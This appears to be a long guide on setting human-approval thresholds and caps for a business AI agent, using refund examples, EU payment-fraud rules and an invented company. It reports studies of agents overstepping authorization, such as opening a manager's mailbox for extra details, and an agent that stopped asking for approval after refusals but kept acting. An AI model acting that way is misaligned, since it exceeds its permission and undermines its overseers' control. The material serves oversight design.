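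The software can also block actions itself. In tests with two small models, blocking reduced the number of runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. The paper recommends that software block what it can recognise as a violation and send a person the cases it cannot resolve, with the missing evidence marked. The software needs complete records to recognise violations reliably. When the researchers removed part of the records, it detected only 51 of 80 violations that involved earlier steps.

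Agents also exceed their task over several steps without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has, but searches the private CRM history and a manager's mailbox for extra details. In the paper's tests, the models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Every task contained a tempting shortcut, so these figures do not measure how often agents overreach in ordinary work. But for 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the extra access was usually unnecessary.

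An employee who reviews only the finished email may find it unusually well informed and approve it. The screen should therefore list the records the agent opened. This list would also help with attachments, for example when a customer asks for a copy of their complaint and the agent saves the whole case, including staff notes, as a PDF. The file name and recipient would look right, but the list would show that the notes were included.

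A reviewer who sees only one case at a time cannot detect some violations. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that if a rule limits how private information influences what an agent discloses, checking it requires comparing separate runs. Suppose two customers report identical cracked lamps. The agent offers one a full refund and the other only a replacement, because a staff note calls the second customer difficult. Each reply looks reasonable by itself. The shop could detect the difference by comparing samples of similar cases, or prevent it by hiding staff notes from the agent.

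### What an approval request should show

The approval-screen study suggests showing the original limit, the exact action, its relevant history and its combined effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends adding whether the company can undo the action. For the shop's three kinds of action, the request would contain:

| | Payment | Email | CRM change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Refund policy and cap | Rule on promises and private data | Fields the agent may change |
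| Exact action | Amount, payee and account | Full text, recipient and attachments | Record, old value and new value |
| History | Order price, earlier refunds | Records opened, sources of each attachment | Who asked for the change, and how the shop verified them |
| Effect | New total paid to this customer | What the recipient will learn or be promised | Which later payments or emails will use the new value |
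| Undo | Only if the recipient returns the money | Not once the email has left | Yes, if the shop kept the old value |

Here is a specimen for a refund above a $200 cap:

```
REFUND FOR APPROVAL

Policy           Refund damaged items only.
                 Above $200, an employee decides.
Action           Refund $240.00 to the card used for order 4471
Order            4 lamps at $60.00, delivered October 2
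Customer's email "Two of the lamps have cracked bases.
                 Please refund me."
Earlier refunds  3 since April, $180.00 in total      [open]
Effect           Refunds all 4 lamps. The customer's total
                 since April becomes $420.00.
Missing          No photograph
Undo             The shop cannot take the money back

[Approve] [Change amount] [Refuse] [Refuse all compensation]
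```

A short prompt, such as "Refund $240 for damaged lamps?", would look correct because the amount matches the order. Code that compares the refund with the order price would also accept the amount. But the customer complained about two lamps, so the refund should be $120. The employee can see this by comparing the email with the line marked "Effect", then correct the amount. The earlier refunds may also lead the employee to ask for a photograph first.

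Ordinary software should fill in every line from the order database, the payment records and the original email. If the agent wrote the summary, it could repeat its own mistake and describe the payment as a refund for two lamps. The employee should also be able to open the records behind each line, because people may trust a confidently worded summary even when it is wrong.

The two refusal buttons address a problem that a developer described in *Let the Agent Do It?* After several refusals, the developer's agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits. "Refuse" rejects the proposed refund and lets the agent propose another amount. "Refuse all compensation" also locks the store-credit and discount tools for that order.

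## European payment rules that tie the limit to measured fraud

The lamp shop chose its $200 refund cap by judgement and has no rule for when to raise or lower it. European payment law ties a similar limit to measured fraud. A bank or other payment provider normally has to get the payer's approval for each online payment. A provider with a low fraud rate may let some payments through without asking, and the lower the rate, the larger those payments may be.

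The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) calls this approval strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets out the details. Payers must identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the provider must also show them the amount and the payee. The authentication produces a single-use code that becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes, much as OpenClaw rejects a command that changes after its owner has approved it.

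Strong customer authentication is an approval gate for human payers. The regulation lists exemptions that a provider may choose to use.

### Exemptions by amount, payee and repetition

Three of the exemptions closely match limits that a company might set for an agent:

| Exemption | Payments that can skip authentication | What still needs it | Limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | Online payments of up to €30, within a running total of €100 or a count of five | The next payment after the allowance runs out | Per-action cap and cumulative cap |
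| Trusted payee | Payments to anyone on the payer's list | Creating or changing the list | Allow-list of payees |
| Recurring payment | Later payments of the same amount to the same payee | The first payment and any change to the series | Standing rule for a subscription |

The low-value allowance starts again when the payer authenticates, not at midnight or after 12 hours. The regulation joins the limits on the total and the count with "or", so a provider can track either. Read literally, both limits exclude the current payment. A provider that tracks the total would let through four payments of €30, because the first three add up to only €90. One that tracks the count would let through six, or €180. With payments of €5, the limit on the total allows 21 and the limit on the count still allows six.

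A shop could use the same kind of reset by letting its agent pay $500 in small refunds before an employee must approve one. But a payer who authenticates sees only the current payment, not the small ones that used up the allowance. The shop's approval screen should therefore list every refund since the last approval, so that the employee checks them before the agent gets another $500.

The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum amount. Once a payer has listed a supplier, the provider may apply it to a payment of €40 or €40,000. An agent can misread an invoice from a genuine supplier, so a company should keep its caps on the agent's payments to listed payees.

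The recurring exemption applies only while the amount stays the same, so if a software subscription rises from €190 to €210 a month, the payer has to authenticate again. However, the exemption does not limit how long the payments continue, so it would not stop an agent's forgotten subscription from running for years.

### Larger payments for providers with less fraud

For payments above €30, a provider can use the exemption for transaction risk analysis. The regulation sets a reference fraud rate for each payment size:

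| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A fraud rate of 0.13% means that €1.30 of every €1,000 paid is fraudulent, while 0.01% means 10 cents. To raise its limit for card payments fivefold, from €100 to €500, a provider has to cut its fraud rate to a thirteenth. The exemption doesn't cover payments above €500, however low the fraud rate.

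To exempt a payment from authentication, a provider must have a low fraud rate and must also score the payment's risk as it happens, using the payer's spending history and other information. It cannot use the exemption if it finds abnormal spending, unusual information about the device, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. A €90 payment may therefore need authentication even at a provider whose fraud rate allows exemptions up to €500. Similarly, an agent could be allowed to refund up to $200 unless the customer has already had two refunds that month.

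### How providers calculate the rate

Providers calculate the rate separately for card payments and credit transfers, over a rolling period of 90 days:

```
             value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments
fraud rate = ---------------------------------------------------
                      value of all remote payments
```

The calculation uses the amount of money rather than the number of cases, and the two can move in opposite directions. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports that the number of fraud cases in Cyprus fell 5% year on year in the second half of 2025, while their value rose 16%. A shop that tracked only the number of wrong refunds could similarly miss that they were getting larger.

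A fraudulent payment counts in full toward the fraud rate even if the provider gets the money back. Otherwise, a provider with a good recovery team could report a low rate while letting through many fraudulent payments.

The denominator of the fraud rate includes payments that the payer authenticated, so a low overall rate can hide a high rate among exempted payments. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in remote card payments, of which €20 million are exempted from authentication. If it has €50,000 of fraud, its overall rate is 0.05%, low enough for the €250 limit. But if all of that fraud is in the exempted payments, their rate is 0.25%, nearly twice the highest reference rate in the table. The regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for each exemption at least every quarter, but the overall rate decides whether they qualify. A shop should base its agent's cap only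 on refunds the agent made on its own, because correct refunds by employees don't show how reliable the agent is.

An auditor must check the method, the risk model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor can work for the provider but must be independent of its operations. The provider must use an external auditor in the first year it uses the exemption and at least every three years after that. Regulators can require external audits more often and can ask for the full reports.

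### A provider that gains the exemption and loses it

Suppose a provider handles €200 million in remote card payments each quarter. Its limit under the risk exemption would change like this:

| Quarter | Fraud | Rate | Limit after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €160,000 | 0.08% | €100 |
| 2 | €100,000 | 0.05% | €250 |
| 3 | €140,000 | 0.07% | €250, with a report to the regulator |
| 4 | €160,000 | 0.08% | €100 |
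| 5 | €110,000 | 0.055% | €250, once the provider has notified the regulator and shown evidence |

After the third quarter, the provider must immediately report that its rate has passed 0.06% and explain how it plans to lower it. After a second consecutive quarter above 0.06%, it must immediately stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It keeps the €100 limit because its rate of 0.08% is still below 0.13%. To reach the €500 limit, the provider would have to cut its fraud to €20,000 a quarter.

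The regulation is not entirely clear about the third quarter in the example. One article exempts a payment only if the fraud rate is at or below the reference rate, which seems to end the exemption as soon as the rate goes above it. Another requires the provider to stop using the exemption only after two quarters above the reference rate. The example follows the second article, but a company that writes such a rule for an agent should state what happens after the first quarter above the reference rate.

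In the example, waiting also allowed more fraud. At a rate of 0.06%, the provider would have had €120,000 of fraud in each quarter, or €240,000 in the third and fourth quarters combined. Its actual total for those two quarters was €60,000 higher.

### Recent fraud figures

Official figures suggest that authentication works, especially for cards. In December 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that it remained effective against the types of fraud it was designed to prevent. An earlier report by the two authorities found lower fraud rates for authenticated card payments than for unauthenticated ones, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*. Fraud accounted for 0.031% of the value of all card payments in the first half of 2023.

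Providers choose which payments to exempt from authentication, and criminals look for payments they can make without it. The difference in fraud between authenticated and unauthenticated payments therefore does not show exactly how much fraud authentication prevents. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) describes repeated small card payments meant to avoid detection or exploit the exemptions.

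Payment fraud across the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. That percentage is far lower than the reference rates, but it covers every kind of payment, including very large bank transfers between companies. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* attributes €2.5 billion of the losses to credit transfers and €1.3 billion to cards. Cyprus Mail reported that fraud in the euro area reached €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, 8% more than a year earlier.

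Authentication is less effective when criminals deceive the payer instead of stealing a password. Such manipulation accounted for 70% of fraudulent credit transfers in the Cyprus figures. A deceived payer may identify themselves correctly and approve the exact amount and payee, so the payment passes the check even though the money goes to a criminal.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2, but the rates and limits above still apply. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation in October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives December 14 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. Most of the new rules will apply from late 2028 or 2029, 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

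The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), agreed in April 2026, leaves the exemptions to new technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The EBA must base exemptions on the risk of fraud, the amount or frequency of payments, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer. It must also specify how providers calculate fraud rates, including how to divide fraud between the payer's provider and the merchant's provider. Exemptions therefore remain linked to measured fraud, but the percentages may change.

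The agreed text also allows some recurring bank transfers to vary in amount. The payer and payee must agree in advance on the frequency, the amounts and the circumstances in which the amounts can change, and the payer must authenticate when setting up the arrangement. This rule applies as soon as the regulation enters into force. It would suit an electricity bill better than the fixed-amount exemption does. A company could write a similar standing rule for an agent, allowing a supplier's monthly invoice to vary with the number of lamps delivered, at an agreed price per lamp.

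Payers will also have to authenticate when they raise their spending limits or change their contact details online.

### Payments that an agent starts

The 2018 regulation has no separate category for AI agents. It deals with payments that a "payer" initiates, so the treatment of an agent's purchase probably depends on how the buyer and the provider set it up.

If the buyer approves the final purchase, the provider can authenticate the buyer as usual. Authentication is harder when the buyer is absent, because the authentication code must match a specific amount and payee. An open AP2 mandate to spend "up to $200" has no exact amount, so it doesn't seem to meet that requirement by itself.

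The buyer could instead authorize the merchant to collect the money later. Under the text agreed in April, a payment that the merchant initiates without the payer's involvement doesn't need authentication. The payer has to authenticate when setting up the permission if this happens remotely and the payment provider is involved. The text also exempts refunds of such payments, so authentication would not be a check on a complaints agent that issued them, and the shop would need to add its own.

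The 2018 regulation also exempts payment systems available only to business customers, if the regulator is satisfied that the systems are at least as secure as PSD2 requires. A company whose agent pays suppliers through such a system may have no person authenticating each payment, so it should ask its bank which checks remain.

One of them may be a check that the payee's name matches the account number. The Paypers reports that providers in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025. The agreed text lets business customers opt out when they send payments through automated channels. A company should keep the check on for an agent, because it may reveal that a supposed supplier has given somebody else's account number.

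### A loss rate for the shop's agent

The shop can use the same basic method for refunds. It calculates a loss rate by dividing the value of the agent's wrong refunds over 90 days by the value of all refunds the agent made without approval in that period. It decides the cap for each loss rate in advance, and has the refund tool lower the cap if the rate gets too high. Without rules set in advance, a manager might treat one good month as proof that the agent is ready, or explain away a bad one.

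A payment provider loses its higher limit after two bad quarters and can regain it after one good quarter. This protects shoppers from extra checks caused by a brief rise in fraud. The shop should probably do the reverse, lowering a cap after one bad period and waiting for two good ones before a person raises it again. If it lowers a cap unnecessarily, an employee only has to review some extra refunds.

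The European percentages don't suit a shop, because they depend on a very large number of payments. According to the ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026), people and businesses in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments in the second half of 2025, of which 19%, or about 9 billion, were remote. If the shop's agent makes 20 refunds of $60 a day, it pays out $108,000 in 90 days. One wrong refund in that time gives a loss rate of 0.056%, just within the rate for the €250 limit, and three give 0.17%, too high for any of the limits. The shop needs its own rates, and has to allow for the uncertainty of a figure based on so few mistakes.

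Wrong refunds are also harder to find than payment fraud, because a customer who receives $240 instead of $120 has little reason to complain, while a cardholder has a reason to report a fraudulent charge to the bank. The shop has to look for wrong refunds itself by checking a sample of refunds against the orders and emails.

It also needs to define a wrong refund in writing before it starts counting them. One employee may accept a refund made without a photograph of the cracked lamp, while another counts it as wrong. If the definition changes between quarters, the loss rate can fall even though the agent's decisions stay the same.

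The payment provider has an auditor and a regulator to detect such changes. In a small shop, the manager who chose the agent may also count its mistakes and set its cap. The shop's outside accountant could check some of the same refunds without seeing the manager's verdicts, and the shop could leave the cap unchanged until the two settle any differences.

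## Setting the thresholds for one company

Norwick is an invented company that sells invoicing software to small businesses by subscription. Its agent takes 400 actions a day, which include answering customers' email, issuing refunds, paying suppliers and updating customer records. All figures for Norwick are assumptions that a real company would replace with its own.

| Assumption about payments | Symbol | Value |
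|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's payments that are wrong | p | 1% |
| The reviewer's catch rate | d | 60% |
| Cost of one review (three minutes at $40 an hour) | c | $2 |
| Share of correct payments that a reviewer refuses | f | 5% |
| Cost of refusing a correct payment | w | $10 |

### When a review pays for itself

Of 1,000 payments, about ten are wrong, and the reviewer stops six of them. The 1,000 reviews cost $2,000, so they pay for themselves only if each of those six payments would have lost Norwick more than $333. In general, with L for the loss from one wrong payment, review is worthwhile when:

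```
p × d × L > c

L > c / (p × d) = $2 / (0.01 × 0.60) = $333
```

L is the loss, which may be smaller than the payment. If Norwick usually recovers half of a wrong payment, it loses $333 on a $667 payment, so the break-even payment doubles. A $500 payment may need review when it goes to a stranger but not when it goes to a regular supplier.

Reviewers also refuse good payments, and each refusal costs something, such as a second look or an annoyed customer. The full condition is:

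```
p × d × L > c + (1 - p) × f × w
```

Of the 1,000 payments, 990 are correct. The reviewer refuses about 50 of these, and each mistaken refusal costs $10. This adds roughly $495 to the cost and raises the break-even loss from $333 to $416.

The catch rate matters most, and it is the figure a company is least likely to know. The assumed 60% is close to the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked when they had to approve every action. Anthropic's professional testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous shell commands. At that rate, the reviewer stops 1.36 of the ten wrong payments, and the break-even loss rises to $1,471.

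The formula compares review only with no review, so a high break-even loss caused by careless reviewers doesn't justify giving the agent a higher cap. Suppose Norwick makes 1,000 payments of $1,000 and cannot recover the wrong ones. Careless review costs $2,000 and prevents $1,360 in losses. Dropping it would save a net $640, but Norwick would still lose $10,000 on the ten wrong payments. A break-even loss of $1,471 is therefore a reason to repair the approval gate or move these payments to the draft tier. Assuming that change costs $5 a payment and stops 90% of the errors, Norwick would spend $5,000 and prevent $9,000 in losses.

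### The first cap

On the first day, Norwick doesn't know that p is 1%, so it starts with every refund in the draft tier. An employee compares each draft with the order and the customer's email. After about a week, the employee has checked 180 drafts and found no errors. By a standard statistical rule, the error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 180, or about 1.67%.

Norwick uses that pessimistic figure in the formula:

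```
$2 / (0.0167 × 0.60) = $200
```

The agent may therefore refund up to $200 by itself. Counting wrong refusals would raise the limit to about $249, and recovering half the money would double it to $400. Norwick has measured neither wrong refusals nor recoveries, so it starts at $200.

The employee has to check the 180 drafts much more thoroughly than in an ordinary review. If the employee skims them and catches only 60% of errors, the error rate could be 2.8% even after a week in which no errors are found, and the cap should be $120.

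The same method gives a second threshold, above which a payment should go to the draft tier instead of review. Drafting costs $3 more per payment than review and stops another 30% of the errors. At an error rate of 1.67%, drafting is worth the extra $3 when a wrong payment would lose the company more than $600.

A cap on the amount also changes which errors go unreviewed. An extra zero will usually push a refund above the cap, where a person sees it. Below the cap, most errors will be refunds to the wrong customer, duplicates, and refunds that the policy doesn't allow. The payments that reach a reviewer probably have a higher error rate than the rest, so reviewing them is more worthwhile than the formula indicates.

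### The daily cap

Norwick's agent makes 24 refunds a day of up to $200 each. They average $50, for a daily total of $1,200. At an error rate of 1.67%, the company loses an average of $20 a day, so a manager might conclude that a daily cap hardly matters.

An agent's errors are correlated, so losses on the worst days can be much higher than the average. If the agent misreads a new cancellation policy in the morning, it may repeat the mistake with every customer until the evening. If it got stuck in a loop and issued 500 refunds of $199, it would pay out $99,500.

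Norwick therefore sets the cumulative cap separately, based on how much it could lose in one day without harming the business. Its finance manager chooses $2,000. This stops the loop after ten refunds and still leaves room for the usual $1,200 in refunds on an ordinary day. Once the cap is reached, further refunds that day need an employee's approval.

The right daily limit depends on how soon somebody would notice a mistake. If nobody looks at the log from Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent can lose $2,000 on Saturday and another $2,000 on Sunday. Norwick could have the refund tool apply a single $2,000 limit to the whole weekend.

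The ceiling can also be based on expected spending. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential with a ceiling of total base salaries plus a margin. The hardware that processes the payments blocks anything above that ceiling. With a margin of 50%, Norwick's ceiling for small refunds would be $1,800. This method detects an unusual day sooner, but if normal spending grew to $10,000 a day, it would allow a loss that Norwick can't afford. Norwick should calculate both figures and use the lower one, but it is keeping $2,000 for now because one week of refunds is a poor guide to what is normal.

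### Customers who know the cap

The formula treats p as a fixed property of the agent, but p also depends on what customers ask for. Once customers learn that refunds up to $200 are granted without questions, some will ask for $195, and the error rate just below the cap will rise even though the agent has not changed.

Norwick can make the cap harder to learn by leaving it out of the prompt, since the refund tool enforces it. The model then can't repeat the number in an email. Customers can still work it out by comparing fast refunds with slow ones, so Norwick adds a limit of $200 per customer over 90 days and sends a random one in ten of the smaller refunds to an employee.

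The company should also count refunds by size. Suppose that two of the 24 daily refunds fall between $150 and $200 in the first month, and eight do three months later. Honest customers have no reason to shift that way, so an employee should read those eight before the company considers raising the cap.

### Harm without a price

For most email and CRM actions, nobody can put a number on L. If the agent sends one customer another customer's invoices, the result might be an apology, a lost account or a report to the data protection authority.

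By the same formula, a $2 review is worthwhile at an error rate of 1.67% if the error would cost more than $200. As a rough test, a manager can ask whether she would pay $200 to take back a wrong email of a given kind. She probably would if the email promised free service, but not if it gave the wrong opening time. The test is less useful when the same error could do no harm or lead to a lawsuit.

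Norwick uses ordered bands for these actions. A band places an action in a tier without claiming to know how many dollars separate one tier from the next:

| Property | A: autonomous | R: review | D: draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | None, or up to $200 | Above $200, up to $600 | Above $600 |
| Recipient | Nobody outside the company, the card used for the purchase, or the address on the customer's record | A listed supplier, or a new email address | A new payee, or a whole mailing list |
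| Content | Wording an employee has approved, or text that stays inside the company | The agent's own words to a customer, a promise, or a mix of two customers' data | A legal statement, or data about many customers |
| Undo | Norwick can undo or cancel it, or can lose only money within the caps | Only with the recipient's help or hours of work | Nobody can undo it |

Norwick assigns each action to the tier required by its strictest band. It doesn't average the bands, because three harmless properties would then outweigh a legal statement. For example, a reply that admits liability belongs in the draft tier even though it costs nothing to send and goes to a known customer.

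People will disagree about the bands. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 study of approval gates for coding agents, a language model rated the same 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 as a cautious one. Norwick should have two employees rate each action separately and, where they differ, use the stricter rating until they have discussed it.

### The full table

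Before rating an action, Norwick asks whether the agent's job ever requires it. If not, Norwick withholds the tool for that action. The daily numbers below are assumptions and add up to 400.

| Action | Per day | Amount | Recipient | Content | Undo | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 to the original card | 24 | A | A | A | A | Autonomous |
| Refund above $200, up to $600, to the original card | 4 | R | A | A | R | Review |
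| Pay a listed supplier up to $600 | 4 | R | R | A | R | Review |
| Any payment above $600 | 1 | D | R | A | R | Draft |
| Pay a new supplier, or new bank details | 1 | R | D | A | D | Draft |
| Template reply to a known customer | 130 | A | A | A | A | Autonomous |
| Reply in the agent's own words | 23 | A | A | R | R | Review |
| Email promising a credit of up to $200 | 5 | A | A | R | R | Review |
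| Reply to a legal claim | 2 | A | A | D | D | Draft |
| Look up one customer's record | 170 | A | A | A | A | Autonomous |
| Add a note, labelled as the customer's claim | 30 | A | A | A | A | Autonomous |
| Merge two customer records | 6 | A | A | R | R | Review |
| Export the customer table | 0 | A | D | D | D | Withheld |

The agent takes 354 of the 400 actions alone. An employee reviews 42 and completes four drafts.

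Template replies count as cancellable because Norwick holds them in a queue for 30 minutes of working time. Without the delay, they would need review under the last column, and the employee would have 172 requests a day instead of 42.

The agent may refund $150 without asking, but it may not promise $150 in an email, because the refund tool counts refunds toward the caps and nothing counts promises written in free text. If Norwick built a tool that recorded each promised credit and counted it with the refunds, the agent could make the promise in a templated email, and small credits could move to the autonomous tier.

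Supplier payments go to review even below $200, because the 180 checked drafts were all refunds, and an agent that reads complaints well may still misread invoices. If Norwick wants the agent to make small supplier payments without review, it has to check a separate set of drafts for those payments.

Microsoft recommends additional approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes. Norwick doesn't give its agent permission to export, so a tired reviewer can't approve an export by mistake. If Norwick needs the agent for a large one-off correction, it can grant the permission for an afternoon. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, so the software should revoke the permission automatically.

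### How much one employee can review

At three minutes each, the 42 reviews take about two hours a day, and the four drafts take another half hour. Reviewing all 400 actions would take 20 hours and cost $800.

Even if a company is willing to pay for more human review, lowering the threshold might let more harm through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. The software gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends so many requests that the reviewer tires and misses more of the dangerous ones.

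| Requests before attention drops | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Norwick shouldn't copy the 64%. Emre Turan chose mostly difficult actions for the study, and he judged that 83 of the 125 needed approval or should never run. Sending most actions to a person is sensible when two thirds are dangerous, but Norwick expects about one error in a hundred.

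The fatigue curve is easier to apply to Norwick. Suppose its reviewer starts to tire after 25 requests. Their catch rate would average 93% of its initial level over 42 requests, but only 29% over 400. If the initial rate is 60%, reviewing all 400 would stop only 17% of errors, and the break-even loss at a 1% error rate would rise from $333 to about $1,150.

Reviewing 42 actions therefore stops more harm than reviewing all 400 if those 42 account for more than about 31% of the harm. They probably do, because they include nearly all the large payments and every promise. If the 42 were chosen at random, they would account for about a tenth of the harm, and Norwick would stop more by having all 400 reviewed, even by a tired reviewer.

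If the reviewer tires after only ten requests, the average over all 42 falls to 75%. Splitting the requests evenly between two employees would bring it back to 94%. Norwick could also reduce the number of requests by adding templates, since more than half are replies in the agent's own words.

All this rests on a simulation. Turan says the result follows directly from the assumed curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real people. Real reviewers may regain their attention after a break, which the simulation doesn't allow for. It also assumes they make no mistakes on the first request, which overstates their accuracy. The order of requests matters too. If Norwick could put the riskiest first, adding harmless ones at the end would do no damage, but customers write all day and an urgent refund can't wait for the queue to be sorted.

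One billing error at Norwick could produce hundreds of refund requests in a morning, and a tired reviewer could miss a large wrong payment among them. The simulation assumes a reviewer who tires after 25 requests. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to review, a bad action has a 40% chance of approval after 50 routine ones. If it sends 26%, the chance stays at zero until about 100. Norwick can set an alarm at 60 requests a day and have the software hold any further requests until a second employee takes over.

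### Comparison with official guidance

IMDA's framework lists four kinds of action that may need a person's approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to approve. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments and sent messages. Taken literally, that covers all of Norwick's 34 daily payments and 160 emails, which would take nearly ten hours to review. But IMDA also describes a looser arrangement, where a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount". Norwick's $200 cap fits that description.

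Norwick's table rates each kind of action in advance, so it can miss unusual behaviour. IMDA's example of this category is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. A $180 refund to a customer who pays $15 a month is similarly odd, although all its bands in the table are A. Norwick should add a rule requiring review of any refund worth more than three months' subscription.

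National cyber agencies are stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Norwick's agent moves money and reads customer records, which puts much of its work outside that limit. But the document also recommends controls for riskier actions, with approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate and by a person as well when they are high.

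The restriction probably describes where to start. The document also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy and to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Norwick's week of drafts follows that order, though a week is short.

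Norwick also departs from the guidance by giving one agent all three tools. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the calls. Norwick's caps would limit how much money it lost in such an attack, but not how much customer data. Splitting the agent would reduce both risks.

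Norwick sends its moderate cases to an employee rather than to another agent, because the manager agent in Project Vend granted most of the requests it should have examined. A second agent could still be useful as an extra filter before requests reach the employee.

The break-even formula also conflicts with the priorities of the joint guidance. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. The formula trades these off against efficiency. It lets Norwick skip $48 of daily reviews on small refunds because they would prevent only about $12 of losses. This is defensible for refunds as long as the $2,000 cap limits the loss on the worst day, but it would be a poor reason to skip reviewing an email that nobody can take back.

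IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, put a similar table into practice. Dayos scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of the requests, such as password resets, and the user who made the request confirms the result. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, such as security changes. Norwick's corresponding shares, leaving out lookups, are 80%, 18% and 2%. Dayos is stricter with its riskiest work, since Norwick's agent at least drafts the reply to a legal claim. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year on licences but gives no error rates, so the example shows that such tiers are workable, but not that they are in the right place.

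In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies how to secure agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the replies. The most common recommendation was least privilege combined with isolation and checks while the agent runs. The digest also lists the view that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy. These are the opinions of companies, many of which sell security products, not NIST rules. NIST has been preparing its own sets of security controls for AI systems. It planned to release a public draft of the first set in fiscal year 2026, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

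None of these documents gives a dollar amount or a catch rate, so a company has to supply both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if no approver is available. At Norwick, a $400 refund requested on Saturday therefore waits until Monday, and the customer gets a template message saying so.

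IMDA also suggests detecting careless reviewers by measures such as how often they refuse or change a request and how quickly they answer. The refusal rate is hard to interpret at Norwick's volume. If 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses only about one every two or three days, so it takes weeks to distinguish them from somebody who approves everything. Response time gives a faster warning. Norwick has assumed three minutes per review and should stop assuming a catch rate of 60% if the median falls to ten seconds.

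## The evidence for raising the limits

After a few months, Norwick wants to raise its agent's refund cap from $200 to $500. Refunds between those amounts are in the review tier. Under the break-even formula, a $500 cap is reasonable if no more than 0.67% of these refunds are wrong. Norwick cannot observe that rate directly, so it has to check past refunds and work out how high the rate could still be.

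### The rule of three

Suppose an employee checks n refunds and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The rule of three finds the error rate at which that chance is only 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = -2.996
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the error rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

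For a $500 cap, 3/n has to be at most 0.67%, so Norwick needs 450 clean refunds. On the same assumptions, each $100 increase in the cap requires another 90 clean refunds.

A few errors do not rule out the higher cap, but they increase the number of refunds Norwick has to check:

| Errors found | Refunds needed for a $500 cap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 450 |
| 1 | About 710 |
| 2 | About 945 |
| 3 | About 1,165 |

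Two errors in 1,000 refunds give an upper bound of about 0.63% on the error rate, which is low enough to support the proposed cap. A third error would raise the bound to 0.78% and lower the supported cap to about $430.

Norwick should choose the number of refunds before it starts. If it plans on 450, finds one error and then extends the count to 710, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.67% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

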